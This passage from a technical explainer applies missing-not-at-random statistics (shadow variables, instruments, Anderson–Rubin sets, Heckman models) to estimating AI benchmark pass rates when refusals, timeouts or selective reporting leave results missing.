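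An Anderson–Rubin set avoids the division by testing each candidate answer separately. If all 280 missing tasks in the weak log would pass, the reference model should have passed about 54.5% of them, its rate on the reported passes. It passed 46.4%, which is 2.2 standard errors too low, so a 95% test rejects this candidate. If none of the 280 would pass, the expected rate is 44.4%, only 0.4 standard errors from the observed rate, so this candidate stays in the set. Testing the candidates in between gives a set of pass rates from 49.5% to 74.6%, barely narrower than the worst-case bounds.

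The confidence set contains every parameter value whose test statistic is below a fixed chi-squared cutoff. *Weak instruments in multivariable Mendelian randomization* (2024), which applies the method to genetic data, explains that the cutoff is valid however weak the instrument is. If there are more equations than parameters, the set can be empty, which means that no value fits the data and the model is probably wrong. A very short set may therefore reflect either a strong shadow variable or a model that the test nearly rejects at every parameter value.

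The same procedure for the coefficient gY often gives an unbounded set. If none of the tasks with missing results would pass, then every pass is reported, which corresponds to an infinite gY. In the weak log, the 95% set for gY runs from about −1.4 to infinity. This range includes zero, so we can't rule out that the missingness is ignorable.

Dufour (1997) proved in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics With Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* that unbounded confidence sets are unavoidable in problems of this kind. If a parameter with an unlimited range becomes unidentified at some point, any valid 95% confidence set must be unbounded with a probability of about 95% or more near that point. A method that always gives a finite interval has a confidence level of zero. Correcting the standard errors or bootstrapping doesn't help if the interval is still always finite.

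The confidence level is the lowest coverage over all possible truths, so a level of zero doesn't mean that the interval always misses. Coverage can be far worse for some truths than for others. The theorem is also milder for a pass rate, which is bounded. As the relevance of Z approaches zero, there must be at least about a 90% probability that a valid 95% set is at least as wide as the whole range of possible pass rates.

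Bücker measured the coverage of both methods for gY, using 400 data sets per row.

| Relevance ρ | n | Wald coverage | Anderson–Rubin coverage | Anderson–Rubin sets that were bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 97.6% | 94.8% | 52.7% |
| 0.50 | 8,000 | 93.2% | 95.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.20 | 500 | 93.0% | 96.3% | 15.5% |
| 0.20 | 8,000 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 58.5% |
| 0.05 | 500 | 92.1% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
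| 0.05 | 8,000 | 90.5% | 95.3% | 6.8% |
| 1/√n | 500 | 92.1% | 96.0% | 1.8% |
| 1/√n | 8,000 | 90.9% | 95.0% | 2.0% |

The Anderson–Rubin sets cover the true value about 95% of the time throughout, but when the shadow variable is weak, this is because almost all of them are unbounded. For any fixed relevance, more data eventually fixes the problem. In the bottom two rows, relevance falls as the sample grows, and the Wald interval stays unreliable.

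In this design, the Wald interval misses the true value at worst about 10% of the time instead of 5%, which is fairly mild undercoverage. The larger practical problem is that it always looks informative. At ρ = 0.05, an analyst would almost always get a finite Wald interval from data for which the Anderson–Rubin test does not reject arbitrarily large coefficients in at least one direction.

Software can also compute the set incorrectly, because most programs test candidates on a finite grid. In *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification*, Moreira and Schlemper (2026) checked 158 specifications from five well-known applications in economics. A standard grid-search command misreported whether the set was bounded in more than 40% of them. They replace the grid with exact algebra where the test statistic allows it, but Bücker notes that this can't be done with the exponential weights used here.

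For a continuous outcome, effective sample size also limits the search. Bücker's formula gives the largest coefficient the search can reach as about 1.5 with 1,000 observations and 2.4 with a million. In simulations, the search reached larger coefficients than the formula predicts, and the gap widened with sample size, but the limit still rose slowly, from about 2.5 with 2,000 observations to 3.5 with 128,000. A weaker shadow variable requires a wider search but doesn't raise this limit, so the search may stop too early and return what looks like an ordinary finite interval. A pass-or-fail log without covariates avoids this problem because the analyst can test every possible number of passes among the missing tasks.

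### Checks before reporting an estimate

Bücker recommends a few diagnostics, most of which need only the log and the fitted reporting probabilities. The table below shows the results for the three invented logs. The intervals in the last two rows are for these 1,000 tasks only, so they leave out the uncertainty from sampling tasks.

| | Original log | Weak reference model | 5% of failures reported |
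|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance (chi-squared) | 166 | 6.3 | 24 |
| Largest weight | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Effective sample size | 662 | 662 | 104 |
| Worst-case bounds | 49.5% to 77.5% | 49.5% to 77.5% | 49.5% to 97.8% |
| Wald interval | 51.3% to 58.7% | 33.2% to 76.8% | 40.0% to 70.0% |
| Anderson–Rubin set | 51.1% to 58.5% | 49.5% to 74.6% | 49.5% to 66.4% |

To check whether Z is relevant, an analyst can fit a model of the outcome to the reported results with and without Z, then divide the improvement in fit, a chi-squared statistic, by the number of coefficients that Z adds. Bücker compares the result with 10, a conventional threshold for instrumental variables. The weak reference model scores 6.3. Its p-value is about 0.01, so an analyst who checked only statistical significance would have accepted it. An estimate can still be imprecise at 10. In this log, a reference model that just reached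 10 would leave a standard error of about 9 points.

To check overlap, the analyst can look at the largest weight and the number of reported failures. A weight of 20 means that one odd result, such as a failure caused by a bug in the scoring code, counts as 20 tasks. If the model has covariates, the analyst should also check the weights within each subject, because the overall figures can look reasonable even when one subject has only one or two reported failures.

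Analysts should calculate the effective sample size from the fitted reporting probabilities, including their dependence on the outcome. In the right-hand log, assuming that results were missing completely at random would make all the weights equal and give an effective sample size of about 518 instead of 104. For continuous outcomes, even the correct calculation is unreliable when the weights are extreme. In one of Bücker's examples with two million observations, the theoretical value was 96,000, but three simulated samples gave 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000.

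**Shape of the confidence set.** An analyst can check whether the Anderson–Rubin set reaches either end of the worst-case range, is empty, or comes in separate pieces, which would suggest that the equations have more than one solution. The analyst can then repeat the calculation at another confidence level. In the original log, the 99% set still excludes the lower bound of 49.5%, but only just, with a test statistic of 2.67 against a cutoff of 2.58. In the other two logs, even the 95% set includes the lower bound. When that happens, the analyst should report the set alongside the 55%, because the log is compatible with every missing task being a failure.

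## Can a variable that predicts missingness be used instead?

A missingness instrument V changes the chance of reporting but is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns each task to one of two harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its prompts and tools and runs it as an agent. If one harness triggers more refusals and the model is equally capable in both, the harness is a missingness instrument. On its own, such an instrument usually narrows the range of possible pass rates but doesn't determine a single rate.

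Levis and Kennedy define both kinds of variable in *Discussion of "Causal and counterfactual views of missing data models"*. The two kinds compare as follows for a pass-or-fail outcome.

| | Shadow variable Z | Missingness instrument V |
|---|---|---|
| Must predict | The outcome | Whether a result is reported |
| Must be unrelated to | Reporting, given Y and X | The outcome, given X |
| Where the analyst can check relevance | Tasks with reported results | All tasks |
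| Enough for a single pass rate? | Yes | Usually not |
| Example | A reference model's result | A randomly assigned harness |

In the original log of 1,000 tasks, the worst-case bounds on the pass rate are 72% to 90% on tasks the reference model passed and 27% to 65% on tasks it failed. The reference model's result can't be a missingness instrument, because that would require the same true pass rate in both groups, and these bounds don't overlap.

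### How much the instrument narrows the bounds

Suppose the evaluator splits 1,000 tasks evenly between two harnesses, with these results:

| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) |
| Reported failures | 200 (40%) | 100 (20%) |
| Missing results | 100 (20%) | 250 (50%) |
| Worst-case bounds | 40% to 60% | 30% to 80% |

Because the assignment was random, the true pass rate should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. It must therefore lie where the two ranges overlap, between 40% and 60%. Ignoring the harness would give bounds of 35% to 70%.

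Harness B does not tighten the bounds here, because its range contains harness A's. It would tighten them if it reported a larger share of passes or of failures than harness A. If it reported 45% passes, for example, it would raise the lower bound to 45%, even with half its results missing.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Semiparametric Estimation with Data Missing Not at Random Using an Instrumental Variable*, explain the remaining uncertainty by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of equations. With a pass-or-fail outcome and a two-valued instrument, there are six unknowns but only five independent equations from the log. The unknowns are the pass rate, the share of tasks in one harness, and four reporting probabilities, one for passes and one for failures in each harness.

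Any true pass rate from 40% to 60% fits the example. If the rate is 50%, harness A reports 80% of both passes and failures, while harness B reports 60% of passes and 40% of failures. If it is 55%, harness A reports a larger share of failures than of passes, and harness B reports a larger share of passes than of failures. *Implementation of Instrumental Variable Bounds for Data Missing Not at Random* (Marden, Wang and colleagues, 2018) likewise describes the two basic conditions as insufficient.

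The instrument allows a test that was not possible with the original log. If the harness has no effect on the outcome and results are missing at random within each harness, both reported pass rates estimate the same true rate. They are 50% in harness A and 60% in harness B, a difference of 2.5 standard errors. If the assumption about the harness holds, this difference is fairly strong evidence that the missingness is nonignorable.

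### Assumptions that give a single answer

The best-known way to get a single answer is the selection model that the economist James Heckman published in the 1970s. Gkatzionis, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2024), in *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, set out its two equations, one for the outcome and one for whether it is observed:

Y = Xβ + ε

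R = 1 if Xγ + αV + u > 0

The errors ε and u follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the unobserved factors that make a result more likely to appear also tend to raise the score. The average reported score is then too high by

ρσ × λ

where σ is the standard deviation of ε, and u has a standard deviation of 1. The number λ, called the inverse Mills ratio, depends only on the probability of reporting. It is 0.35 when 80% of results are reported and 0.80 when 50% are.

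Suppose the tasks had continuous scores, with reported averages of 50 in harness A and 60 in harness B. The true average μ would satisfy

50 = μ + 0.35 × ρσ

60 = μ + 0.80 × ρσ

which gives about 42. A version for pass-or-fail outcomes keeps the normal errors but counts a task as a pass when its hidden score exceeds a threshold. In the harness example, it gives a pass rate of 43.2%.

Tchetgen Tchetgen and Wirth (2017), in *A general instrumental variable framework for regression analysis*, replace the normal distribution with an assumption about the size of the selection bias. The simplest version assumes that the pass rate among reported tasks exceeds the pass rate among missing tasks by the same number of percentage points in both harnesses. Under this assumption, the difference in the example is 33.3 points and the overall pass rate is 43.3%.

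Sun and colleagues show that a logistic formula for reporting also gives a single answer if V and Y do not interact:

P(R=1 | V, Y) = expit(g0 + gV·V + gY·Y)

This requires the odds of reporting to be higher for a pass than for a failure by the same factor in both harnesses. In the example, the factor is 3.8 and the pass rate is 44.2%.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Multiplicative Instrumental Variable Model for Data Missing Not-at-Random*, instead assume that the harness multiplies every task's chance of being missing by the same factor. Harness B then loses the same mix of tasks as harness A, only more of them. Compared with harness A, it reports 30 points fewer results, including 10 points fewer passes, so one in three missing tasks would have passed:

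(40 − 30)/(80 − 50) = 1/3

Adding a third of harness A's missing 20% to its 40% reported passes gives 46.7%.

| Added assumption | Passes among A's missing tasks | Passes among B's missing tasks | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors | 16% | 26% | 43.2% |
| Constant difference in pass rates | 17% | 27% | 43.3% |
| Constant odds ratio | 21% | 28% | 44.2% |
| Same factor for every task | 33% | 33% | 46.7% |
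| Harness A loses results at random | 50% | 40% | 50.0% |

All five rows fit the log exactly, so no test on this log can show which is right. The top three all assume that both harnesses lose results in much the same way, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If random crashes cause the gaps in harness A and refusals cause those in harness B, the bottom row is right. The 46.7% estimate also has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their ratio becomes unstable when the reporting rates are close together.

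GMM can estimate the logistic version. Unlike a shadow variable, V appears in the formula for reporting, so the analyst needs another equation to estimate its coefficient. Sun and colleagues derive this equation from the condition that V is unrelated to the outcome. When the analyst weights each reported task by the inverse of its reporting probability, the pass rate must be the same in both harnesses.

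The formula still has to be right. Sun and colleagues simulated data sets in which it wrongly left out a covariate. The 95% interval for the mean contained the true value 81.3% of the time with 2,000 observations and 50.1% with 5,000, because the interval narrowed around the wrong value. Their doubly robust estimator kept its coverage near 95% when its model of the reported outcomes was correct, but it also needs a correct model of how reporting depends on the outcome.

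Sun and colleagues applied their methods to a household survey in Mochudi, Botswana, where 952 of 4,997 adults had no HIV test result. They used the interviewers' gender, age and experience as instruments. The survey assigned interviewers at random, so these characteristics could affect whether people agreed to a test without affecting whether they had HIV. HIV prevalence was 21.4% among people with results, and the doubly robust estimate for all adults was 25.8% (95% interval 17.4% to 34.2%). That interval is almost as wide as the worst-case bounds of about 17% to 36%, which come from counting every missing result as negative and then as positive.

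For the same survey, Zhang and colleagues estimate a prevalence of 38.4% (interval 33.1% to 43.7%) among people without results and 24.7% (interval 18.6% to 30.8%) overall. These intervals are inconsistent. People without results are only 19% of the sample, so 5.3 points of uncertainty about them adds about 1 point of uncertainty to the overall figure. Even with the uncertainty about everyone else, the overall interval should extend no more than about 2 points either side of the estimate, but it extends about 6.

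### Heckman's model without an instrument

An analyst can fit Heckman's model without V, but the correction depends entirely on the assumed normal distribution. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much this matters by training neural networks on simulated data. Half the outcomes were missing, and the correlation between the two errors was 0.9. The table shows how the methods performed in regions where outcomes were rarely observed. The intervals should cover 90% of outcomes, and the outcome noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

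| Method | Coverage with instrument | Coverage without | Bias with instrument | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heckman, two steps | 88.9% | 40.3% | 0.002 | 0.778 |
| Heckman, joint fit | 89.1% | 84.7% | Near 0 | 0.582 |

The two-step method estimates the reporting equation before the outcome equation, while the joint fit estimates both together. Without an instrument, the joint fit's coverage looks acceptable only because its intervals are very wide. Its estimates are off by more than one standard deviation of the noise, and it estimates the correlation as 0.14 instead of 0.9.

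Howe also tried reweighting the observed data using the true probability of observation given the covariates and the instrument. Coverage was only 43.1% even with the instrument present, because those weights can't correct for missingness that depends on the unseen part of the outcome.

Howe then fitted Heckman's model to published benchmark results from Papers with Code, a public archive that closed in 2025. Researchers report their methods' results on only some standard data sets, and Howe had no instrument for that choice. In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation reached its limit of plus or minus 1. The data probably contain too little information to estimate the correlation, since a value of plus or minus 1 would mean that the unobserved reasons for reporting a result perfectly predict the unexplained part of the score. The other estimates disagreed in sign, with 0.87 for a pair of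 image recognition benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation. Howe treats these fits as a warning rather than as estimates of reporting bias.

### Candidates in AI evaluation

A harness can strongly affect missingness. LatchBio, which publishes biology benchmarks, ran Claude Fable 5.1 on them in September 2026. On SpatialBench-Verified, the model refused 49.3% of the time in a harness called Pi and 16.8% of the time in Claude Code. Pi had the higher refusal rate on every benchmark LatchBio compared. With Claude Opus 5, Claude Code had the higher rate on every benchmark outside biosecurity, so an evaluator would have to measure the effect again for each model.

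We can be much less certain that the harness is unrelated to the outcome. Random assignment ensures that both harnesses get similar tasks, but a harness with better tools or clearer prompts could help the model pass more of them. LatchBio doesn't report pass rates by harness. Outside biosecurity, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis, typically after about 1,900 tokens of output and four commands. A harness that changes how the model works through a task could therefore affect both its refusals and its answers.

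Even a modest effect of the harness on success would change the estimate. Suppose harness A in the example raised the true pass rate by 5 points, and the same share of missing tasks would still have passed in both harnesses. The estimate for harness A would fall from 46.7% to 43.3%. If harness A lowered the pass rate by 5 points, the estimate would rise to 50%. An evaluator can measure the effect directly on topics the model never refuses. In LatchBio's tests, these included work on model organisms such as zebrafish and mice. The effect could differ on other topics.

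The multiplicative assumption has its own problem with tasks that a model almost always refuses. Refusals on SpatialBench-Verified were 2.9 times as common in Pi as in Claude Code. If that factor applied to every task, no task could have more than a 34% chance of refusal in Claude Code, because the chance in Pi can't exceed 100%. But LatchBio found that Fable almost always refused tasks on pathogen biology. If a benchmark contained such tasks, the analyst would need to handle them separately, with few or no reported results to learn from.

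An evaluator could write two wordings of each task, one more likely to trigger a safety classifier, and assign them at random. This is easy, but the wording can also change how well the model understands the task. A developer could avoid that problem by randomising the classifier's threshold instead, which changes what it blocks without changing the underlying model. But a developer who can do this could often run the tasks with the classifier off.

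**Random outages.** These satisfy both conditions for a missingness instrument and still don't help. Suppose half the tasks in the original log run during an outage that randomly destroys half of their results. Reported passes fall from 49.5% to 24.75% in this group, and all reported results fall from 72% to 36%. The outage has removed passes and failures in proportion, so it reveals nothing about why the other results are missing. The bounds from the affected group, about 25% to 89%, are wider than the original 49.5% to 77.5%. The multiplicative formula gives

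(49.5 − 24.75)/(72 − 36) = 68.75%

which is the uncorrected pass rate again, although the true rate is 55%. Its assumption fails because the outage raises the chance of a missing result from 10% to 55% for passes but only from 50% to 75% for failures.

Howe suggests page limits and benchmark release dates as possible instruments for missing benchmark results in papers but doesn't test them. A strict page limit could make authors leave out their weaker results, which is the kind of loss that needs correcting. But authors choose where to publish, and papers in venues with short limits may describe different kinds of work. A benchmark's release date strongly affects which results are missing, because a paper can't report results on a benchmark that doesn't exist yet. But every result is missing before the release, so papers from that period add no more information than a total outage. Later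 papers also tend to describe better models. Neither variable explains why individual tasks are missing from a log.

### Methods that need neither variable

Educational testing has a similar problem with questions that students skip. Holman and Glas (2005), in *Modelling non-ignorable missing data mechanisms with item response theory models*, estimate how far the missing answers can be ignored and try to correct for those that can't. Their model gives each person an ability and a separate tendency to omit answers, and allows the two to be correlated. If weaker students skip more questions, the model can use their omissions to help estimate their ability.

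This approach replaces the instrument with the assumption that whether a person omits a question depends on the question and the person's general tendency to omit, but not on whether their answer would have been right. Pohl and Becker (2020), in *Performance of Missing Data Approaches Under Nonignorable Missing Data Conditions*, tested it on simulated exams with 3,000 people and 32 questions. When omissions followed this assumption, the average ability estimate was almost exactly right.

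The method failed when omissions depended on the answers themselves. In one simulation, people omitted 45% of the answers they would have got wrong and 15% of those they would have got right, a pattern close to the one in the original log. Ignoring the omissions overstated average ability by 0.453 standard deviations, and the joint model still overstated it by 0.439. In a more extreme version, where people omitted only answers they would have got wrong, the model detected a strong link between ability and omission but removed very little of the bias. Standard measures of fit did not distinguish this case from one in which the model worked.

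An AI evaluator would also need results from many models on the same tasks. With one model, there is only one ability and one tendency to refuse, so the evaluator can't estimate how the two are related. Even with many models, the method would be a poor choice if developers left out individual failures.

Maity (2025), in *Estimation with missing not at random binary outcomes via exponential tilts*, proposes a method for pass-or-fail outcomes that can work with a single log. It assumes a formula for the number of missing tasks per reported task. With one known feature t, such as task length, the formula is

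w(y, t) = exp(a_y + b_y × t)

The coefficients can differ between passes and failures. The analyst chooses them so that the reweighted reported tasks have the same distribution of features as the missing tasks.

Several sets of coefficients may fit equally well. In Maity's counterexample, the features of passes and failures follow two normal distributions with different averages. The missing tasks therefore form two groups, but we can't tell from the log which group contains the passes. If one group had short tasks and the other long ones, the same data could fit either a model that passes the short tasks or one that passes the long ones.

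To rule this out, Maity requires that the log odds of passing among reported tasks not follow certain curves as t changes. A straight line is one of these curves, so the method can fail when an ordinary logistic regression fits the reported results perfectly. A quadratic curve is acceptable. A single yes-or-no feature can never meet the condition, because a straight line always fits two points.

An analyst can check this condition against the reported results, but not the exponential formula. If the formula is correct, some of the information in the features acts as a shadow variable, and the method finds it without the analyst naming it in advance. This is useful when there are many features and no obvious candidate, but the analyst must then rely on a claim about the shape of a curve instead of a claim about how evaluators lose results. A claim about how results are lost is usually easier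 to investigate, for example by asking the evaluator what happened to the missing runs.

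## Do evaluation logs contain a valid shadow variable?

No published study appears to apply a shadow variable to AI evaluation logs. Candidates include another model's results, the time people need for each task, and an automatic grader's assessment of the transcript. Whether any is valid depends mainly on how the results went missing.

*MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge their own abilities, lost 28% of the results in parts of one experiment to API failures. Its headline result was a 72.9% fall in a failure rate between two test conditions. Reweighting the reported results by their observed features left the fall at 72.9%, while counting missing results as wrong lowered it to 55.5%. Bounds that allowed for nonignorable missingness ran from 12.3% to 77.8%, a range that a valid shadow variable could narrow.

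*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) estimates how well a classifier would have done on the inputs it declined, but assumes these results are missing at random. Wang and colleagues correct for nonignorable missingness, but in records used to evaluate decision policies, such as hospital data that end early when patients die. Chen and colleagues use a language model's measurements as a shadow variable, but the missing outcomes are people's rather than a model's.

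### The candidates

A reference model's result is the easiest to obtain, because anyone who has the tasks can run a second model on them. But the second model may refuse some of the same tasks. Anthropic lists six Claude models with classifiers that can decline a request. Other tasks can't be run with any model. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, a few tasks need such large software containers that the test system times out before any agent can start. A task that both models refuse, or that neither can start, has no result from either model.

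Relevance is less of a worry. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that in tests by the evaluation group METR, the average correlation between different models' success across tasks was about 0.73, compared with 0.50 between Y and Z in the original invented log. But METR's tasks take people anywhere from seconds to hours, and every model does better on the short ones, so the correlation is probably lower once X includes task length.

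A fallback model runs only on refused tasks, so its results show how often it passes those tasks, but not how often it passes tasks that the evaluated model passed or tasks that the evaluated model failed. An analyst who wants to use it as the reference model can fill this gap by running it separately on every task.

The analyst should then use separate runs for the refused tasks too. According to Anthropic, if a classifier interrupts a streamed response, the fallback model continues from the partial text, so its result partly reflects the evaluated model's work. Using such results for missing tasks and separate runs for reported ones would mean Z is measured differently in the two groups, which violates exclusion.

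Results from an earlier version of the evaluated model should be highly relevant, since that version probably shares many of its weaknesses. They are like the original house price that Miao and colleagues used to help estimate the current price. Developers have these results for their own models, but outsiders often have only the summary score.

Old results can also become unreliable as a benchmark changes. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. After the repairs, the pass rates of five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mainly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. An earlier model's failure on one of those tasks is weak evidence of whether a newer model would pass. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases to show whether old runs are still valid, need regrading or need repeating.

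Human completion time is available for every task in some benchmarks. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long computer tasks, two annotators timed each task and recorded how long a skilled person would need. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR uses expert estimates or times from quality checks where it has no reliable times.

Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time a task takes a person explained about 80% of the variation in success rates. A single model's pass or fail is harder to predict. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the five tested models had a mean score below 0.3 on 76.3% of tasks that would take a person more than two hours, but also on 44.4% of those that would take less than half an hour.

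*BRIDGE* (2026) shows how to fill in missing human times, either from models' performance or by asking a language model to estimate them from the task description. Only the estimates from descriptions are safe here, because times predicted partly from the evaluated model's reported results depend on which results are missing.

An automatic grader could be the most relevant candidate shadow variable, because it reads the evaluated model's attempt. But if a classifier blocks a request immediately, the grader has no attempt to read, and graders sometimes refuse too. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one automatic judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance-rating test, while another declined none.

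Interrupted transcripts are also harder to grade. Suppose a grader predicts success for 90% of passes and 10% of failures on complete transcripts, but for 70% and 30% on interrupted ones. The correction would then give a pass rate of 59% instead of 55% for the original invented log. Giving the grader only the opening part of every transcript would make its predictions comparable across transcripts, but less closely related to the outcome.

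A worse problem is that archived transcripts can contain the correct answers. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined an airline customer-service benchmark on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. To score a conversation, the software carried out the correct actions itself and accidentally saved them among the agent's actions. Liu found such actions in 68% of 2,334 records. They appear only where scoring took place, so an automatic grader reading these records would see the correct actions for reported results but not for missing ones.

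### Exclusion under each cause of missingness

A pass-or-fail outcome is a coarse measure of difficulty. Among the tasks that the evaluated model fails, those the reference model passes are usually easier than those both models fail. If difficulty still affects reporting given Y and X, exclusion fails for any candidate shadow variable that measures difficulty, and most candidates do.

The table gives a rough judgement of whether exclusion holds for each combination. It leaves out the fallback model, which becomes an ordinary reference model once it has run on every task.

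| Cause of missing results | Reference model | Earlier version | Human time | Automatic grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocks the prompt | Needs detailed covariates | Needs detailed covariates | Needs detailed covariates | Nothing to read |
| Classifier stops a run midway | Plausible given subject and length | Less plausible | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Crash, time limit or token limit | Invalid if it follows difficulty | Invalid if it follows difficulty | Usually invalid | Doubtful |
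| Developer leaves out failures | Plausible unless it compares rivals | Doubtful | Plausible | Often no transcript |

A candidate shadow variable must be valid for every cause of missing results, because R combines them all. For example, a reference model's result might be valid for refusals, but it fails for the whole log if a quarter of the missing results come from crashes on hard tasks.

### Blocked prompts and interrupted runs

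A classifier that uses only the prompt makes its decision before the evaluated model runs. Once the analyst controls for everything in the prompt that affects this decision, the decision is independent of the outcome. The results are then missing at random, so the analyst needs good covariates rather than a shadow variable.

Including only the subject in X may not be enough. Suppose the classifier blocks the most technical virology questions, which are also the hardest. Among the virology questions that the evaluated model would fail, those the reference model passes are less technical on average, so they are more likely to have a result. Exclusion then fails because X omits how technical each question is. The analyst could ask a language model to rate this from the prompt and add the rating to X.

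The bigger obstacle is that some subjects have almost no reported results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. An August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, but queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. When LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 in September, the model answered only 7 of the 100 tasks in one benchmark.

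A shadow variable doesn't help in a subject with no reported results, because the correction works by multiplying reported passes and failures. With seven results, the analyst would have to use those seven tasks to estimate the reference model's pass rate separately for reported passes and reported failures, and the worst-case bounds would be 93 points apart. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* rules out the problem by assuming that the classifier has some chance of answering every input.

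An analyst could use data from other subjects, for example by assuming that, of the items the reference model passes, the evaluated model passes the same share in virology as in chemistry. But that is an assumption about the evaluated model's ability, and the exclusion condition does not justify it.

A shadow variable is more useful for interrupted runs, because the refusal may depend on what the model has written, and therefore on the outcome, even among tasks with identical prompts. In 40% of the mid-analysis refusals that LatchBio recorded, the model had already opened a common type of biological data file.

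The reference model's result is plausibly excluded here if X includes the task's subject and length. Length matters because a longer run gives the classifier more text to react to. Human time belongs in X for the same reason, so it can't also be the shadow variable. An earlier version of the evaluated model is a riskier reference than an unrelated model, because if it approaches tasks in the same way, its success may predict whether the evaluated model would write something that triggers the classifier. An automatic grader reads the same text as the classifier, so the features that lead the grader to predict success may also cause the refusal.

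### Faults that follow difficulty

Hard tasks take longer and use more compute, so they are more likely to hit a limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed attempts ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. An evaluator who discards timed-out runs could therefore lose many failures, probably on longer tasks.

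Faulty environments may also be more common among hard tasks. The 28 tasks repaired for version 2.1 included 19 hard ones and only 2 easy ones. This evidence is indirect, because most of the repaired tasks had unclear instructions or unfair tests, which produce wrong scores rather than missing ones. On some repaired tasks, however, the reference solution or agents reached the memory or disk limit.

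Every task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 has a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models now rarely reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals and runs that exceed the limit on output tokens. Whether a run exceeds the token limit depends partly on how much the model writes. Claude Sonnet 5, which sometimes hit the token limit, used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

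The invented log shows how much damage this can do. The true outcomes are the same as before, and 90% of passes are still reported. But faults now leave failures on harder tasks unreported more often, so the log contains 60% of failures on tasks the reference model passed and 46% on tasks it failed.

| | Reference model passed | Reference model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reported passes | 360 | 135 |
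| Reported failures | 60 | 161 |
| Missing results | 80 | 204 |
| Total | 500 | 500 |

The identifying equations are

360 × w(1) + 60 × w(0) = 80

135 × w(1) + 161 × w(0) = 204

The solution is w(1) = 0.013 and w(0) = 1.256, which gives a pass rate of 50.1% instead of 55%. The implied reporting probabilities are 98.7% for passes and 44.3% for failures. Both are possible values, so the analyst can't tell from them that the estimate is wrong.

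The error comes from the 229 missing failures. The reference model passed only 40 of them (17%), but the method assumes that it passed 27%, as it did among the reported failures. It passed 28% of all the missing tasks, so the method estimates that nearly all of these tasks are failures, when 55 are actually passes.

A larger violation can expose itself. If the log contained 80% of failures on tasks the reference model passed and 40% of failures on tasks it failed, the equations would be

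360 × w(1) + 80 × w(0) = 60

135 × w(1) + 140 × w(0) = 225

and w(1) would be −0.24, which implies an impossible reporting probability of 132% for passes. That is because the reference model passed only 21% of the missing tasks, compared with 36% of the reported failures.

The first example is close to the boundary between the two cases. With 62% instead of 60%, w(1) would be slightly negative. But in a log of this size, chance can move w(1) that far, so an analyst could not tell whether a small negative value was just sampling error.

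Adding a measure of difficulty to X would make exclusion more believable, because it would then have to hold only among tasks of similar difficulty. It would also weaken the shadow variable, because the reference model's result predicts the outcome largely through task difficulty. Any further covariates needed to make exclusion believable would reduce relevance further.

The missing outcomes are known in one real case, the HAL airline benchmark. Its software scored a conversation only if it ended in certain ways, and recorded the rest as failures. Liu found that the software had scored 98% of conversations for an agent program built for the benchmark, but only 51% for a general-purpose one. The logs contained enough information to score the rest. Doing so raised the general-purpose program's pass rate on 41 of the 50 tasks from 30% to 43%.

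If the software also scored 51% of conversations on those 41 tasks, it scored about 70% of the passes and 37% of the failures. Part of that gap reflects the type of task, which an analyst could record in X. Most of the extra passes came from tasks that required only reading the database. On tasks that required changing the database, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%.

These records would allow a direct test of the method. The same nine AI models ran in both programs, so each model's result in the specialised program could serve as the shadow variable. An analyst could compare the corrected pass rate with the known one. They could also check exclusion, which is normally impossible because the check requires the missing outcomes.

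### Developers who choose what to report

A developer who deletes failures after seeing the scores may ignore a reference model's results when choosing what to delete. If so, those results are a valid shadow variable, and this is the most favourable case for the method.

But developers compare their models with rivals. Failing a task that every model fails is less embarrassing than failing one that a competitor passes, so a developer might report more of the failures that its rivals share. Suppose the log contains 54% of the failures on tasks the rival also failed, but 40% of those on tasks it passed. If the analyst uses the rival's results as Z, the method returns 58.9% instead of 55%, and the reporting probabilities are again valid. This estimate is too high, whereas faults on hard tasks made it too low.

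An earlier version's result has the same weakness. If the new model fails a task that the old one passed, the developer may see a regression and leave the result out, or suspect a fault and rerun the task. An obscure reference model that the developer had never tested would be safer than a leading rival or an earlier version.

Human time is also a plausible shadow variable here, because a developer who looks only at scores has little reason to check it. But it may be too weakly related to a single model's outcomes to give a precise estimate. The automatic grader usually can't be used, since a developer who deletes a result is unlikely to publish its transcript.

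### When the selector predicts the outcome

Bücker proves that no useful shadow variable exists among the information that some selectors use. The standard example is a bank that decides which loan applications to accept and sees repayment only for those it accepts. It predicts repayment from the applicants' characteristics V, such as income and credit history, using the most accurate score f*(V) that it can build. Acceptance then follows

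R = η(f*(V), U)

where U is random noise unrelated to V and Y, and a higher score always means a higher chance of acceptance.

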